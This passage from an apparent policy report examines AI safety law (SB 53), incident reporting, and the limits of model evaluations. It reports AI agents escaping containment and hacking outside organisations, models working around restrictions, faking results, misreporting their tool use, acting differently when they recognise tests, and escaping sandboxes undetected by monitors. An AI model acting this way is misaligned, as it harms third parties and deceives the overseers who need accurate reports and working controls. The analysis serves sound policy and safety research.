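An earlier version of SB 53 might well have covered the incident, because it treated theft of model weights and loss of control as reportable even if nobody was harmed. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says late amendments added the requirement of death or bodily injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

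New York and Illinois adopted an identical definition of a critical safety incident, though their reporting duties do not begin until January 2027. They copied the definition before anyone knew how well it would work, although states are supposed to learn from one another by copying rules that have succeeded. If one of them had kept the earlier wording, lawmakers could have compared how the two versions applied to a real case. Instead, one incident exposed the same gap in all three laws.

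The reporting deadlines differ, which could have mattered if the laws had also covered models that compromise their developer's own systems, and if the alert of 27 June had counted as discovery. New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours, would then have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. California, which allows 15 days, would have required one by 12 July, during the break-in. An earlier report might still have changed nothing, because SB 53 lets the emergency office review reports and pass them on but doesn't let it stop an evaluation.

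SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That fairly describes the rules about who must report, but the July incident raised doubts about what they must report. The Legislature would have to take up that question itself.

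### Who changed what

OpenAI's own account describes the most concrete changes. The company paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in that kind of training or in evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this might have stopped the run that staff allowed to continue on 27 June.

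OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitors for its review of the incident, when it already knew what behaviour they needed to catch, and the next incident may look different.

OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, the broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it wants the law to require that models be monitored during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that it also wants stronger protection against models circumventing a developer's internal controls.

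The proposed monitoring duty would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems in June, which was a more useful warning because it came first. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI supported four more California bills in September, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

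On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order was prompted by alarm about rogue AI incidents and revives parts of SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED soon after the incident that he still thought SB 53 was strong. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress during both interviews and by the second had begun to emphasize AI safety more, so his new position may reflect political learning as well as second thoughts about the law.

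California is the clearest example of a government changing course because of the incidents, although it has so far only ordered that regulations be written. It saw a weakness in its own law and began to revise it, much as experimentalists recommend, but it drew ideas from its own vetoed bill rather than from another state's results. Other states may still learn from California. New York and Illinois, for example, could correct their definitions before anyone has to rely on them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

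The European Union had a broader reporting rule before the incident. Its voluntary Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, even if no one was injured. This rule fits the attack on Hugging Face better than American laws do, though it is less clear how it applies to a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share confidential information with other countries if they sign an agreement. American regulators could then learn from European reports before their own laws improve.

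### Why the published counts are not rates

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

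By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one June incident, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

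A reader might want to rank the companies by these figures, but a published count depends on at least four things:

published incidents = activity × true rate × share detected × share published

Suppose that company A's agents carry out 10 million tasks in a year and cause 4 incidents per million, or 40 in all. The company detects three-quarters of them and publishes all of those, so it reports 30. Company B's agents carry out 2 million tasks and cause 20 incidents per million, which also makes 40. The company detects a tenth of them and publishes half of those, so it reports 2. Company A therefore looks more dangerous, even though company B's agents cause five times as many incidents per task.

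For the real companies, outsiders know none of the four numbers on the right-hand side. No law requires developers to publish how many tasks their agents carry out, or under what safeguards. How much they detect depends on how hard they look, and OpenAI reviewed its past training and evaluation records closely after July. This may be one reason so many of its published cases come from May and June. A drop in later months could mean its agents behaved better, or that nobody had yet examined those months as carefully.

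Definitions of an incident also differ. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Under this definition, faking a test result and breaking into another company each count as one incident, as presumably does an attack that involved 700 agents.

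Companies' silence about incidents is the hardest part of the record to interpret. When KQED published its story in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. The story listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers among those that had not. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards, so its earlier silence did not mean it had nothing to report. Companies that disclose more also attract more criticism, which gives the others a reason to stay quiet. California's first yearly summary of critical safety incidents won't fill the gap. Under the officials' interpretation of the law, it won't even include the attack on Hugging Face.

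Delays are easier to compare than incident counts, because nobody needs to know how many tasks the agents carried out. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its part in the attack nine days after the break-in began, but Australia waited about three months. In July, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, and the company took two months to detect and report it. Comparing delays still leaves out every incident that a company has not yet found or disclosed.

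### Learning or luck?

This episode gives some support to the idea that near misses lead people to improve. Within two months of its disclosure, OpenAI had changed its controls and asked for a stricter law, and the governor had revived parts of a bill he once vetoed. Dillon and Tinsley found that people tend to treat a near miss as a success, but OpenAI publicly treated this one as a failure.

OpenAI's response earlier in the summer fits their finding better. On 5 July, staff discovered that someone had taken control of an important internal service. They repaired it and restarted the hacking evaluations two days later. No outsider had complained, and the event probably looked like a security problem they had solved. The company acted very differently once there was a victim and the public knew about it. If companies need a victim and publicity to respond that way, near misses that stay inside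 a company will teach much less than ones that affect outsiders.

Luck also affected how much became known. A new intrusion into OpenAI's own network, separate from the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alert on 19 July. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert. The truth might have come out anyway, because Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. But a victim with less expertise might have noticed nothing. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents also hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it from Reuters.

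Outside investigators saw only part of the July incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the first warnings in May and the discovery on 19 July. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem.

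Other companies could probably learn most from the organisational failures. The software flaws the agents used are specific, and vendors can fix them. But any developer could have a team that notices something odd and doesn't tell the right people, or staff who let a run continue because stopping it is costly. Statoil's investigators found similar problems after both of its near misses in Norway, and the company still struggled to correct them.

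Regulators learned more from the incidents about reporting than about preventing a disaster. A law that requires reports only after injuries will miss some of the most useful warnings, and models can harm outsiders before release, even during a safety test. Regulators did not learn which state's rule makes a company safer, because OpenAI would have operated the same way under any of them.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. They would also need access to the people who made the decisions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the July incident and can demand documents and testimony. He may therefore be the first outsider able to establish why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June. Other regulators will learn from his investigation only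 if he publishes his findings.

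## Can evaluations of AI models replace outcome data?

Outsiders could not calculate rates for the AI incidents of 2026 because they didn't know how many tasks the companies' agents had carried out. In an evaluation, testers choose the tasks and count them. They can repeat a task a thousand times and finish before the model is released to the public. They can also ask the model how to grow a dangerous virus, and nobody has to grow one. If the results reliably predicted catastrophes, a regulator would not have to wait for outcome data.

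Evaluations carry some risk themselves. The attack on Hugging Face began in one, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported a less serious incident. A mistake in the set-up left a hacking test with no solution, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's test infrastructure. The model did no damage, and it is better to discover such behaviour in a test than after release.

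### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems, in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. In 2026 the institute also measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model.

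A tendency test measures what a model does when it has a choice. Anthropic ran an automated audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model's behavior and published the results in the model's system card, a document describing a developer's tests of a new model. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on several traits, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

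A safeguard test measures how much work it takes to get past a model's protections. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safety rules generally rather than for a single question. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

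Catastrophic misuse requires a capable model with weak safeguards, and a model can escape control only if it is both capable and inclined to. Low capability is therefore the most reassuring test result, because a model that can't help make a weapon is safe in that respect even if its safeguards are poor. As models improve, fewer will get that result, and the case for releasing them will depend more on tests of their tendencies and safeguards.

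### One dangerous answer in a million

Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. The chance that testers see at least one such answer in 10,000 queries is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses would give about 1,000 in a billion uses. If 10,000 tests produce no dangerous answers, by the rule of three this only rules out rates above about 1 in 3,300, so the model could still give up to about 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion uses. Testers would need about three million queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

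*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each query. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses once still has some chance of getting a harmful answer on another try. Testers can estimate this chance by repeating the query many times, or calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word of that answer. The result shows how close each query came to a failure, much as the NRC's analysts calculate how close a broken generator brought a reactor to core damage.

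Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries with unusually high chances, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set:

1. For each test query, find p, the chance of a harmful answer.
2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
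4. Fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-a-century flood from a shorter record, gives a reason to expect a straight line. In practice, the line means that whenever the number of queries grows tenfold, the number of zeros in the worst query's odds shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The zeros have fallen from six to four, or by a third, and the forecast continues at that pace:

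| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each to compare forecasts from small samples with results from large ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Forecasts for the single worst query, made across a range of sample sizes, were that close 72 per cent of the time. But their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

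The method underestimated the worst query's danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the scores. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because they can lead a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

The largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the tests. A forecast for a billion uses from a thousand tests would have to extrapolate a thousand times further. Jones and colleagues think this would work, but checking it would be prohibitively expensive.

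A more serious limit is the assumption that real queries resemble the test queries. This may be reasonable for ordinary customers, whose past conversations are a fair guide to their next ones, but it is much less reasonable for a terrorist who changes tactics after each refusal, or for customers who find a use for the model that nobody foresaw when the testers chose their queries.

### Forecasts that researchers checked after release

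In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether they could forecast how often a model would misbehave in real use at OpenAI. They took past ChatGPT conversations, stopped each one just before a reply, and had an unreleased model write the reply. Automated graders counted how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. After the model's release, the researchers repeated the count on its real conversations.

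Across several releases, the simulation correctly forecast whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. But the simulation did no better overall than a naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and beat that forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

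The simulation was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

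Calculator hacking is also a fairly harmless and common fault, so the researchers could find out how wrong they were. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* recommends traditional tests for behaviour that is extremely rare in real use, but that rarity also makes those tests hard to check against real use. Researchers can show that they forecast ordinary faults well, but a regulator then has to judge whether they can also forecast catastrophes.

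### Models that recognise tests

All of these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that current evaluations often fail to predict how models perform in the real world. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that some models can tell evaluations from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

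Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a systematic study of it by Needham and colleagues from the same year, and notes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose of a test of its values. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that evaluation awareness increased with model size in a regular mathematical relationship. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six models and found that all of them represented test prompts and real prompts differently.

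A model can sometimes easily tell tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues asked copies of GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test or real. The copies labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests, along with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. They mostly relied on clues such as exam-style questions. A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted, but in one set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned unprompted in its written reasoning that it was in an evaluation 27 per cent of the time, compared with 0.018 per cent in real conversations.

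Newer models seem to consider more often whether they are being evaluated. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

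| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Cheating fell by almost nine-tenths from one model to the next in the labelled version, but by only two-fifths in the unlabelled version. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But it shows how a model can appear much improved partly because it has become better at noticing or responding to tests.

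Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, so regulators can't assume that test results are a best case. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted its success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

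A regulator can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a few points from every score, because the correction might be positive for one model and negative for another, and it may depend on what each model infers the testers want. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of being in a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Anthropic models. cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how this had changed the model's behaviour, which a regulator would need to correct the scores.

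### Less to read

Testers have partly guarded against these problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that much of what people know about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, comes from such reasoning.

This safeguard is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's pre-release tests of whether a monitor, usually another AI model, can catch an agent that misbehaves. It finds that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The maths test is one example, because a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without written working leaves a monitor much less to read. Recent models are also better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning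 when testers tell them to, though AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor had access only to their actions. According to 凤凰网, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. But the testers used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. It refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

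AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This would make test results harder to compare over time. If testers find less deception in 2027 than in 2026, the models may have become more honest, or the testers may have had less reasoning to read.

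### Measuring a model or measuring a rule

Even a perfect evaluation measures only the model, and rules are just one of many influences on it, along with the developer's budget, staff and data. Some rules hardly affect the model. If Illinois's audits lead a company to guard its model weights better, the weights will be harder to steal, but the model's evaluation scores will stay the same.

Evaluations could help to compare rules that do affect how models behave, such as a duty to make them refuse requests for help with weapons. An independent body would need to run the same tests, with the same access and effort, on models whose developers have different duties. It would also need to do so before and after a rule changes, because models improve for many reasons. The estimate would be:

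effect of the rule = change under the new rule − change elsewhere

Suppose expert testers could defeat every company's safeguards in two hours before the rule. Afterwards, they need eight hours for the companies it covers and five for the rest. The companies outside the rule gained three hours without it, so the rule deserves credit for three of the six hours that the covered companies gained. The licensing researchers used drivers in their twenties as a similar comparison group.

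AISI comes closest to being such a body. It has tested many companies' models before and after release, and says it uses the post-release tests as a baseline for new systems. It found that the strength of safeguards varies between companies. But the leading American developers are all subject to the same state and European laws, so those laws can't explain the difference.

There are also too few frontier developers. Suppose three are under a strict rule and three under a lax one, and all three under the strict rule score better than the other three. If the rule made no difference, the strict group would still take the top three places one time in 20, and the lax group would do so equally often. A split this clean in either direction therefore has a 10 per cent chance of happening by luck, twice the usual threshold for statistical significance. Running more tests on each model wouldn't change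 this, because the rule applies to companies and there are only six.

Comparing American and Chinese models would at least compare developers working under clearly different systems of regulation. But the best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, and Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that their ability to recognise tests rose from almost nothing to nearly the American level within a few months. If their safety scores had improved over the same months, a researcher would struggle to tell whether a Chinese rule had worked or the models had become better at recognising tests.

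Rules can distort test results too. If a legislature sets a pass mark, developers have a reason to train their models on similar questions. The rule can then raise scores, which are only a surrogate for the danger, without reducing the danger itself. Keeping the questions secret would help, although a model may still recognise the style of a test it has never seen.

Testing a measure that a rule would require is much easier than testing the rule itself. Suppose a legislature is considering a law that requires all agents to have a monitor. Testers could run one model a thousand times with a monitor and a thousand times without, and count the undetected escapes. They wouldn't need a second company or jurisdiction for comparison. But the result would not show whether the law would make companies install good monitors and respond to the alerts. Norway's oil regulator had trouble with that step,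 so the legislature would also need evidence from inspections.

### Are evaluations good enough to act on?

Supporters of evaluations can reply that regulators don't need a precise estimate of risk to decide whether a model should be released. Suppose that one new model in ten has a dangerous trait, and that a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, a model that fails the test has a 47 per cent chance of being dangerous, and one that passes has a 2.4 per cent chance.

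Now suppose that dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, so that the test catches only 40 per cent of them. A failure still raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 31 per cent, which is easily enough to justify a delay. But a pass lowers it only to 7 per cent, so a pass is now much weaker evidence of safety. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens the case for approving models that pass more than the case for stopping models that fail.

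Realistic tests can also be harder for models to recognise. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, an Alignment Forum post about the same work, argues that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses". It says that OpenAI has already used the simulations to inform decisions about model releases. These simulations are a strong reply for everyday misbehaviour but a weaker one for catastrophes, because researchers build them from past conversations, which contain few if any chances to cause a catastrophe.

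Developers also combine several methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits by testers who search for bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. Using several methods is sensible, but they may not fail independently, just as the three versions of a program in Butler and Finelli's example may not. Williams and colleagues point out that detecting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning stopped revealing the model's intentions, testers could miss the same deception in a fixed test, a simulation and an audit.

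Independent evaluators could find out more with better access, but they are short of time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are making it harder for researchers to evaluate frontier models. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that several developers have voluntarily given outside evaluators access to models before release, which leaves the developers free to limit that access.

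## How could AI rules be designed to learn before a catastrophe?

A law could give outside evaluators a right of access and require much of the other evidence that companies now provide voluntarily. But legislators would have to pass it before they know which AI rules work. They would face what policy researchers call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lock in a bad rule and waiting may let the harm happen first.

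When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But he also wanted any approach to rest on empirical evidence.

### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the problem but never published a report on its causes, so other developers learned little from it. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer could show the documents to a jury.

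Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents, because these produce evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures. By its count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

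Its main target is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit heavily. Casper and colleagues call the article's proposals too vague to act on and object that five of its authors did not disclose their ties to companies. They also point out that the tobacco industry used calls for more research to delay regulation.

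The two sides are closer than this suggests. Bommasani's group has since disclosed such ties and given its own warning about the tobacco industry. It now recommends testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. These are mostly process rules, and several are among the 15. The group also favors "if-then" rules, in which lawmakers decide in advance how to respond if certain evidence appears, because people can agree on the response even if they disagree about whether the evidence will appear.

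They still differ on how much proof a substantive rule needs. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying one, but not always. This difference matters for catastrophes because process rules will produce reports, test results and records of near misses, but the outcome data that would meet a high standard of proof will exist only if a catastrophe happens.

### Disclosure with verification

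Singer and colleagues present California's SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what the companies claim. This "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom requested after his veto.

The law lets regulators see what each company considers dangerous and how the company tests for it. A mistake in the law should also do fairly little harm, because a company can replace a poor safety practice without waiting for the legislature. But the law does little to limit the damage from a company's own mistakes. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that SB 53 doesn't define an adequate risk assessment or require particular tests, and doesn't stop a company from releasing a model that fails the tests the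 company chose.

Verification is the weaker part of the design because California requires no outside audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without one, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

Companies also can't disclose what they haven't noticed. After OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody detected this at the time. An honest company could therefore have published reassuring reports for months.

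Verification would have to include a search of run records for such events, because an auditor can't find them by reading only the company's policies. If agents try to leave their test environment in one run out of 1,000, an auditor who reads the records of 3,000 randomly chosen runs has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one attempt, provided the records are accurate.

### Approval before release

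The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further by requiring a company to test a new drug and using the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this combination of compulsory testing and a veto "approval regulation". It produces a lot of evidence because the regulator usually demands more testing than the company would do by itself. Companies also have a reason to behave well, since they will need approval for their next product. If the tests are good, they keep dangerous products from reaching the public.

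Carpenter (2024) explains in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* why drug approval is a poor model for regulating AI. Every patient in a drug trial takes the same molecule, so statisticians can combine results from thousands of people. But developers can adapt an AI model cheaply, and it is unclear which adaptations count as new products. Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to estimate its frequency, knowledge that took medicine a century or more to acquire. Nobody can yet list the possible harms of frontier AI or estimate their probabilities. Countries would also need common rules more than they do for drugs, because AI harms may spread across borders and AI laboratories may move to wherever testing is cheapest.

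A supporter of approval could reply that AI testing is more like a bank stress test than a drug trial, because testers attack the model in the worst ways they can think of and don't need thousands of similar patients. Carpenter takes this reply seriously, but knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a company releases a product. Approval is also more feasible when there are only a few developers to watch, as there are now.

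A rule about release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The regulator would need a veto at an earlier stage. Some proposals that Carpenter and Ezell review would require a licence to develop a model or operate a large data centre.

Carpenter suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so governments could try parts of approval regulation and learn from them. New York and Colorado changed their AI laws quickly, but they did so before the laws took effect. A licensing agency would probably be harder to abolish once it had hundreds of staff and companies had paid to qualify.

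Repealing a rule also doesn't undo the decisions made under it. The FDA can withdraw a drug, but if a regulator lets a company publish a model's weights, people will keep their copies. A regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence before letting a company publish weights than before letting it release a model that it can switch off.

### Staged release and sandboxes

Instead of fully approving or refusing an AI model, a regulator could approve it in stages. Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few healthy people before they give it to larger groups of patients. Similarly, an AI developer could offer a model to a few thousand customers, then to more, with a review after each stage. Regulators would get evidence from real use before many people were exposed.

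By the rule of three, a stage with 10,000 users and no serious injuries is compatible with a serious injury rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If the next stage has 100,000 users, regulators should be prepared for up to about 30 such injuries. They might accept that risk from bad medical advice, since they could stop the release after the first few cases. But staged release gives little protection if a single user can cause a catastrophe, and a developer who picks trustworthy customers for the first stage will learn little about how terrorists would use the system.

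In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under supervision without following all the usual rules. *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano, 2019) reports that Britain's financial regulator launched the first one for financial technology in 2015, and that regulators from Singapore to Arizona followed. A sandbox can show whether a rule is blocking something useful. But companies volunteer, and those that do may be more careful than the rest.

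Romano also describes a trial that avoided this problem. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up a randomised experiment that lifted a restriction on short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) for some companies' shares but not for others. Managers had predicted bad effects, but the SEC found none of them and changed the rule. The trial took place in fairly calm markets, though, and even a well-designed experiment shows little about conditions that don't occur while it is running. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the SEC introduced a new restriction that applies when a share's price has dropped sharply.

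### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the Piper Alpha disaster. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, the claim that a model won't help anyone make a virus might depend on the claims that the model refuses such requests, that a monitor catches any it fails to refuse, and that no one can steal the weights.

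Safety cases suit a technology for which nobody knows the right safeguards, because the regulator doesn't have to specify them. They also make it easier to learn from near misses. If one company's agents get past a monitor, the regulator can find every other safety case that depends on a similar monitor and ask for a new argument. To keep losses small, the regulator must also be able to stop the activity each case covers until the new argument is ready.

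A long argument can seem stronger than it is. If a safety case depends on five independent claims and a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each, the reviewer should be about 77 per cent sure that all five are true. Developers may also look mainly for evidence that supports their conclusion. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led a review of the accident, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. People with enough expertise need to try to prove a safety case wrong, but governments have trouble hiring them.

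### Building capacity while keeping rules light

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to start hiring now so that they can regulate AI well later. They would avoid heavy restrictions for the time being but spend almost without limit on preparation. Their plan includes reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and better security for model weights. They argue that if AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, some wasted public money hardly matters. Institutions also take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of danger may be too late to respond competently.

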